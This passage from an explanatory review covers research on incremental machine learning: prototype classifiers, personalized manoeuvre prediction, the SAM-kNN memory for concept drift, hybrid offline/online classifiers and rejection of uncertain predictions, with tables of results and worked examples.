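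### Fewer stored points than a support vector machine

Losing also compared ILVQ with the incremental support vector machine (SVM), again holding out whole approaches. One version of ILVQ used metric learning, which adjusts how much each feature and combination of features counts in the distance measure. The table also includes a plain nearest-neighbour classifier that stores every training picture. Each cell gives the test error and the number of stored points.

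| Method | After 500 examples | After 1,500 | After 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVQ with COSMOS | 57.1% / 116 | 41.4% / 446 | 35.7% / 949 |
| The same with metric learning | 55.9% / 100 | 40.7% / 377 | 32.9% / 774 |
| Incremental SVM | 59.4% / 363 | 42.5% / 777 | 34.8% / 1,347 |
| Nearest neighbour, storing everything | 58.0% / 500 | 41.0% / 1,500 | 34.6% / 2,400 |

With metric learning, ILVQ has the lowest error throughout and ends up storing just over half as many points as the SVM. The learned distance measure adds at most 441 numbers (21 × 21) to the roughly 16,000 in the prototypes. Losing concludes that the system outperforms the SVM, but after 2,400 examples this is true only with metric learning. Without it, ILVQ's error is about one percentage point higher than the SVM's. On COIL, the indoor set of 100 objects, the SVM had a lower error than even the version with metric learning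 (4.4% against 5.3%), but it stored more than three times as many points.

The memory saving is the more convincing advantage. Even the best model is wrong on about a third of pictures taken on new approaches to an object. That is far better than guessing among 40 objects, but too inaccurate for a robot that drives over things. These figures also come from recorded pictures, and Losing did not measure how often the robot's caution prevented a wrong action or how many labels a user would be willing to give.

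### Predicting the next manoeuvre

Drivers are too busy to label data, so the second project took its labels from what the car did next. In the 2017 conference paper *Personalized Maneuver Prediction at Intersections*, Losing, Hammer and Wersing tried to predict up to four seconds ahead whether a driver would stop, turn or go straight on. A driver-assistance system could use such a prediction to decide whether to warn the driver.

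Eleven commuters recorded 312 trips between home and work with a phone app and a GPS receiver. The data cover 285 intersections and 5,043 approaches, with about 40 readings per approach. A program labelled them automatically:

- Stop: the car slowed to 5 km/h or less within 20 metres of the intersection.
- Turn: the car did not stop, and its path changed direction by more than 30 degrees.
- Straight: everything else.

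Some labels are wrong, mostly where the shape of a junction makes a turn hard to tell from driving straight on. The task also requires more than memorising a route, because a red light or a car in front can make a driver stop anywhere.

The models use speed, acceleration and distance to the intersection, plus a quantity that combines all three:

AVS = v² + 2da.

Here v is the speed, d the distance and a the acceleration, which is negative during braking. The formula gives the square of the speed the car will have at the stop line if it keeps braking or accelerating at the same rate. For example, a car 20 metres from the line at 10 m/s that brakes at 2.5 m/s² has an AVS of 100 − 100 = 0, so it will stop exactly at the line. If it brakes at only 1.5 m/s², the AVS is 40, so it will reach the line at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

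For each driver, the group trained a random forest on the other ten drivers as an average model. The personal model was an online random forest that started untrained and learned only from that driver's trips. A second personal model also used the GPS coordinates of the intersection. Scoring these models one reading at a time would have repeated the problem with the shuffled pictures, because all the readings from one approach have the same label. A rule that repeats the last label, like the one in the heating example, would be wrong on at most about 2.5% of readings. Losing and colleagues therefore made each model predict a whole approach before it received any of that approach's labels.

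Both personal models had clearly lower error than the average model, even though they learned from much less data. According to Losing's thesis, they became more accurate than it by the third approach to an intersection (the second, according to the conference paper), after one or two days of commuting. Most of the gain came from distinguishing turns from straight driving. The average model recognised 35% of turns, the personal model 42%, and the personal model with coordinates 61%. All three recognised at least 90% of stops.

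### Familiar places or a personal style?

A personal model could outperform an average one because it learns how someone drives, or because it learns the places where that person drives. Losing and colleagues tested these explanations by leaving out different parts of a driver's data, using models without coordinates. When they left out single approaches, so that the personal model still had data from the same intersection on other days, its error was 0.24, against 0.29 for the average model. When they left out every approach to an intersection, the personal model's error rose to 0.30, while the average model's stayed at 0.29. They conclude that the personal model's advantage comes mainly from familiar intersections.

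This doesn't rule out a personal driving style. The personal model nearly matched the average model at unfamiliar junctions, although the average model had learned from roughly ten times as many approaches. Some knowledge of the driver may have made up for the smaller amount of data, but the experiment cannot show this. In a product, a personal model would still offer no benefit on a new road. Losing suggests falling back on a well-tested average model there and in the first days of use. In a 2018 talk, he listed getting average and personal models to work together as an open challenge.

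An average model could also learn the intersections if it had examples of each one from every direction. Losing and colleagues point out that this would take far more data than they had. A company that collected trips from many cars might have enough, but it would have to gather location data that stays private when the model learns inside the car. The study makes a good case for local learning when shared data are scarce, but it doesn't show that a personal model would beat one trained on many drivers who use the same roads.

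Experience with one user also helped in *Personalized Online Learning of Whole-Body Motion Classes using Multiple Inertial Measurement Units* (2019). Four people wore a suit with 17 motion sensors while models tried to recognise actions such as squatting or walking backwards as they happened. Losing reports that the personal models had 21.4% error on the first half of each person's data and 5.6% on the second, compared with 11.6% overall for models trained on the other three people. Each person recorded everything in one session, so the study does not show whether this advantage would last until the next day.

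## Coping with change and declining to answer

The 2018 comparison mostly used shuffled data, but it also included a short test on four streams in their original order. Two of the streams are artificial. In Interchanging RBF, clusters of points suddenly swap places every 3,000 examples, and in Moving RBF the clusters move at a constant speed. The other two are Electricity, which records every half hour whether the electricity price in New South Wales is higher or lower than over the last 24 hours, and Cover Type, where the task is to predict which kind of forest grows on a patch of land. Losing and colleagues tuned each method on the first 1,000 examples and measured online accuracy on the rest.

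| Method | Interchanging RBF | Moving RBF | Electricity | Cover Type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVQ | 76.8 | 76.6 | 72.5 | 88.3 | 78.5 |
| Linear SGD | 44.3 | 40.6 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 66.0 |
| Online random forest | 45.9 | 45.6 | 69.9 | 89.6 | 62.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 29.9 | 17.2 | 63.2 | 54.6 | 41.2 |
| Learn++ | 29.4 | 18.0 | 67.5 | 39.7 | 38.7 |
| IELM | 29.5 | 15.9 | 54.8 | 51.3 | 37.9 |

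The support vector machines finished only Electricity, because overlapping classes again made their models grow too large.

### When forgetting helps

Naive Bayes weights old and new examples equally, so after the clusters swap places, its averages mix the old and new arrangements and fit neither. ILVQ and the linear model keep a learning rate that lets new examples partly overwrite old ones. ILVQ also places each new prototype to suit its most recent examples, and Losing and colleagues give this as the reason it handles the change best.

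Forgetting is harmful on stationary data because old examples are as informative as new ones. Losing measured both effects with a nearest-neighbour classifier that stores only the latest examples. The table shows its error for different window lengths.

| Examples stored | MNIST digits, no drift | Interchanging RBF, sudden real drift |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.3% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| 5,000 | 5.4% | 25.6% |
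| 20,000 | 3.8% | 39.4% |

Losing used this comparison to test for real drift. If a short window reliably performs better than a long one, the old examples must be making performance worse. The test detected real drift in three of six real-world data sets, and a high degree of it only in Electricity.

### A high score from repeated labels

The linear model scores 84.6% on Electricity, about the same as repeating the previous label, as the rule in the heating example does. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) showed that this rule scores about 85% because price rises and falls come in long runs. If the labels were independent, it would score only 51%.

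Žliobaitė also considered a program that looks only at past labels and restarts at random moments. Its accuracy rose from 58% with no restarts to 85% with constant restarts, although the restarts were unrelated to changes in the data. High accuracy on Electricity is therefore weak evidence that a method adapts well. The linear model may also benefit from repeated labels, since with a high learning rate each correction pushes the next prediction towards the latest label. Repetition could favour short windows too, so Losing's test may overstate the real drift in this stream.

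The two artificial streams are a better guide because their drift is known. On these, ILVQ averages 76.7%, the forest 45.8% and the linear model 42.5%. Gower-Winter and Krempl describe the kind of repetition seen in the earlier data set as common in data streams, and they include a baseline that reveals it.

### A self-adjusting memory

ILVQ was not designed for drift. The group's main method for it is the self-adjusting memory, usually combined with a nearest-neighbour classifier (SAM-kNN), which changes how much it forgets as the stream changes. Losing took the idea partly from a psychological model that divides human memory into a short-term and a long-term store. For each new labelled example, SAM does the following:

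1. It adds the example to the short-term memory, a window of the most recent examples.
2. It checks whether a shorter window would work better. It compares the whole window with its latest half, its latest quarter and so on, down to 50 examples, and keeps the length with the highest online accuracy.
3. It deletes examples from the long-term memory that contradict the new one.
4. If the window has shrunk, it takes the examples that dropped out, deletes those that contradict the remaining window, and moves the rest to the long-term memory.
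5. If the memory is full, it compresses the long-term part. It groups the examples of each class into half as many clusters and keeps only the cluster centres.

SAM finds the new example's five nearest neighbours in the short-term memory and measures the distance to the farthest one with the same label. It then finds the five nearest in the long-term memory and deletes any that lie within this distance and have a different label, since these count as contradictions.

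Suppose the user of the heating controller now wants heating at 17 °C, and SAM uses three neighbours instead of five. The nearest recent days are 16 °C (on), 18 °C (on) and 20 °C (off). The two "on" days are each one degree away, so the distance limit is one degree. SAM deletes an old "off" day at 17.5 °C but keeps those at 19 and 25 °C, which are outside the limit.

SAM predicts with three nearest-neighbour classifiers, which use the short-term memory, the long-term memory and both together. It uses the prediction of whichever classifier has been most accurate over the current window. The long-term memory is therefore available when an earlier situation returns, but has no influence while it performs badly.

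### How well the memory works

Losing compared SAM-kNN with five other methods on 13 streams, using the same settings for every stream and a limit of 5,000 stored examples. The table gives the error on some of these streams for SAM-kNN, for a nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed window, and for Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble of incremental trees that had the second-lowest average error.

| Stream | SAM-kNN | Fixed window | Leveraging Bagging |
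|---|---|---|---|
| Moving Squares (steady real drift) | 2.7% | 68.6% | 11.7% |
| Transient Chessboard (virtual drift) | 6.4% | 6.2% | 14.7% |
| Mixed Drift (several types at once) | 13.5% | 28.8% | 26.0% |
| Electricity | 17.7% | 26.6% | 17.6% |
| Weather | 21.9% | 21.5% | 22.2% |
| Cover Type | 4.8% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 12.3% | 23.1% | 21.2% |

SAM-kNN did well on every type of drift, while each of the other methods failed badly in at least one case. In the Moving Squares dataset, examples more than 120 steps old can contradict current ones, and SAM-kNN kept its window mostly between 50 and 150 examples. On the Weather dataset, it relied mainly on its long-term memory. Compressing the long-term memory raised its error only slightly, from 33.6% to 34.1% on average.

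SAM-kNN's large average lead comes mostly from artificial streams, though, and the group created six of the 13 streams itself. On the five real-world streams, a fixed window of 1,000 examples had an average error of 16.8%, against 15.1% for SAM-kNN with the same limit. A simple window can be a reasonable alternative where real drift is slight, as Losing accepts. SAM-kNN was significantly better than three of its rivals in a statistical test, but not significantly better than Leveraging Bagging or the fixed window. On the Electricity stream, SAM-kNN had an error of 17.7%, compared with roughly 15% for Žliobaitė's repeating rule.

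SAM-kNN also has some clear weaknesses:

- Text with many features: on newsgroup posts described by 62,000 word features, its error was 70%, against 22% for naive Bayes. A version of SAM built on naive Bayes reduced this to 27%.
- Irrelevant features: on an artificial stream called LED-Drift its error was 46%, compared with 26% for Leveraging Bagging.
- Noise: SAM trusts new data over old, so many wrongly labelled examples can erase good long-term knowledge.
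- Alternating situations: if two contradictory situations take turns, SAM deletes one while learning the other and has to relearn it each time. A household with different heating habits on weekdays and at weekends could cause this, unless the day of the week is one of the features.

### An ensemble of memories

Losing tried to reduce some of these problems with SAM-E, an ensemble in which several SAMs vote. Each member uses a random 70% of the features and a random number of neighbours between one and seven. Because the number of neighbours also affects cleaning, members delete different examples, and the ensemble can retain partly contradictory knowledge. A separate drift detector monitors the ensemble's error and replaces the worst tenth of the members when it detects a change.

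On 19 streams, with a limit of 1,000 stored examples, an ensemble of ten reduced the average error from 15.4% to 13.2%. Leveraging Bagging had an average error of 18.6% and Adaptive Random Forest 20.2%. A hundred members lowered the ensemble's error only slightly more, to 12.9%. On LED-Drift, the error fell to 35%, still well above that of the tree methods. The ensemble of ten took six to seven times as long to run as a single SAM, so on a small device a gain of about two points may not justify the extra running time.

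### Later tests and extensions

Losing's ranking of SAM-kNN above Adaptive Random Forest depends on the streams, since Verma and colleagues found the reverse in 2026.

In *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift*, Callies, Ntoutsi and Zimek (2026) tested SAM-kNN on artificial streams where one class is much rarer than the other. They used a score that is high only if a model recognises both classes. In one stream, the rare class gradually became the common one and then rare again, and SAM-kNN's score fell faster than that of a plain nearest-neighbour classifier with a sliding window. They conclude that keeping the memory consistent can be harmful when a stream changes strongly and quickly, because an example that looks like noise may be an early sign of change. But SAM-kNN did very well on streams where retaining information is important because some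 examples lie in sparsely populated regions.

The comparison with the plain classifier is flawed because that classifier used 20 neighbours and SAM-kNN only five. When Callies and colleagues varied the number of neighbours in their own method, using more improved the score for recognising both classes. SAM's cleaning may therefore explain only part of the gap.

Hammer also worked on extending the method from predicting labels to predicting numbers. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) cites a paper by Jakob, Artelt, Hasenjäger and Hammer on a SAM-kNN regressor for water distribution networks.

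### A fixed classifier beside a learning one

SAM can delete anything that recent data contradict, which is a risk if a manufacturer needs some knowledge to be kept whatever the customer does. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015) proposed a hybrid for this case in *Combining offline and online classifiers for life-long learning*. It combines an offline classifier, which is trained before delivery and never changes, with an online classifier that starts empty and learns during use.

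Both classifiers store prototypes and return a certainty with each label. Certainty is high when the nearest prototype is much closer than any prototype of another class. The system outputs the label from the more certain classifier. The online classifier learns from a labelled example only if it is the more certain of the two, if the offline classifier is more certain but wrong, or if both have a certainty below 0.6. It therefore skips most examples that the offline classifier already classifies well.

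In *Rejection and Online Learning with Prototype-based Classifiers in Adaptive Metrical Spaces*, Fischer (2016) trained the offline part on half the classes and introduced the other half only during use. The table gives accuracy on new examples of the known classes and of the added ones, for the USPS digits and the robot's Outdoor pictures.

| Method | USPS, known | USPS, added | Outdoor, known | Outdoor, added |
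|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 92.6% | 91.7% | 65.1% | 38.9% |
| Incremental prototypes only | 86.7% | 94.3% | 44.8% | 58.2% |
| Incremental SVM | 91.1% | 95.6% | 52.8% | 65.2% |

The hybrid retains the known classes best but learns the added ones less well. On the Outdoor data, its overall accuracy was 53.2%, close to the 52.1% of the purely incremental prototype method, so the hybrid mainly changed which objects the robot would misclassify. The SVM was more accurate overall, at 59.2%, but stored about eight times as many points.

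Fischer recommends the hybrid for safety-relevant applications, where performance on certain known cases must not decline. The offline classifier cannot forget, but the system can still err on those cases when the online classifier is wrong and has the higher certainty. The design also assumes that the correct label for an input stays the same. Under real drift, the offline classifier would keep giving outdated labels, and the system would use them wherever that classifier had the higher certainty.

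### When certainty is misleading

The hybrid can also fail when both classifiers are accurate on their own data. In *Online metric learning for an adaptation to confidence drift* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2016), the group traced this to metric learning. If one feature alone separates the classes in the factory data, the offline classifier learns to ignore the others. It can then assign high confidence to a new case that differs only in a feature it ignores. The group calls this "confidence drift".

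Their remedy leaves the offline classifier's answers unchanged but recalculates its certainty. The new distance measure is a mixture:

Λ_conf = αΛ_corr + (1 − α)Λ_off.

Here Λ_off is the original matrix of feature weights, Λ_corr is a corrected matrix, and α, between 0.1 and 0.9, sets the balance between the two. The system adjusts Λ_corr when the offline classifier is wrong but more certain than the online one. Repeated errors of this kind raise α.

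In an artificial chequerboard test where one feature was enough at first but both mattered later, the correction raised accuracy on the later data from 49% to 90%. In a version of the hybrid with simpler metric learning, it raised accuracy on the added USPS digits from 59.5% to 84.7%, while accuracy on the known digits fell from 91.3% to 89.1%. It made almost no difference on the Outdoor pictures.

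### Declining to answer

The hybrid always gives an answer, even when both classifiers are unsure. The garden robot instead avoided objects it was uncertain about, and in 2018 Göpfert, Hammer and Wersing, in *Mitigating Concept Drift via Rejection*, studied this option for changing data. Their classifier answers only if its certainty c(x) reaches a threshold θ. For nearest-neighbour methods such as SAM-kNN, they define certainty as

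c(x) = (sum of 1/dᵢ over neighbours with the chosen label) / (sum of 1/dᵢ over all k neighbours),

where dᵢ is the distance from the input x to neighbour i. The chosen label is the one with the largest sum, so close neighbours count for more than distant ones.

Suppose the heating controller uses three neighbours and today is 15 °C. The nearest stored days are 14 °C (on), 17 °C (off) and 11 °C (on), at distances of 1, 2 and 4 degrees. "On" receives 1/1 + 1/4 = 1.25 and "off" receives 1/2 = 0.5, so the controller chooses "on" with certainty 1.25/1.75, or 0.71. It would turn the heating on if the threshold were 0.7, but at 0.8 it would decline and could ask the user.

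On 12 data sets, Göpfert and colleagues tested four classifiers: SAM-kNN, Adaptive Random Forest, and two nearest-neighbour classifiers, one with a fixed window and one with an adaptive window. On average, rejecting the least certain 10% of inputs raised accuracy on the rest by 3.19 percentage points. Rejecting 20% raised it by 5.64 points, with gains ranging from 1.17 to 10.07 points. When SAM-kNN's accuracy on the Outdoor stream suddenly dropped for about 500 examples, it rejected more inputs, and its accuracy on the rest hardly fell.

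Declining to answer also withholds some correct answers. If a classifier that gets 85 of 100 inputs right declines ten and gains 3.19 points on the rest, it gets about 79 of the remaining 90 right. It has withheld five or six correct answers to avoid four or five wrong ones. That is a good exchange for a robot that only has to steer around an object, but a poor one for a thermostat that has to bother its owner each time. In the experiments, Göpfert and colleagues set thresholds to produce the desired share of rejections on each stream. A device would have to choose its threshold before seeing the data, and a fixed threshold could reject far more or fewer inputs after the data changes.

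A more basic weakness of the certainty formula is that certainty is 1 whenever all the neighbours have the same label, so no threshold can reject the answer. Göpfert and colleagues found that this happened for a great many inputs, which limited how far rejection could raise accuracy. After real drift, the neighbours may all be out of date and still agree. If the user now wants heating at 17 °C but the three nearest stored days are all labelled "off", the controller will give the wrong answer with a certainty of 1 until it has stored enough new days or removed the old ones.

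The formula also does not account for how far away the neighbours are overall. Distances of 10, 20 and 40 give the same certainty as 1, 2 and 4, so the formula could give full certainty for an object unlike anything the robot has seen. Göpfert and colleagues suggest taking absolute distance into account, which would help with unfamiliar inputs but not with outdated neighbours, since these can be very close to the new input.
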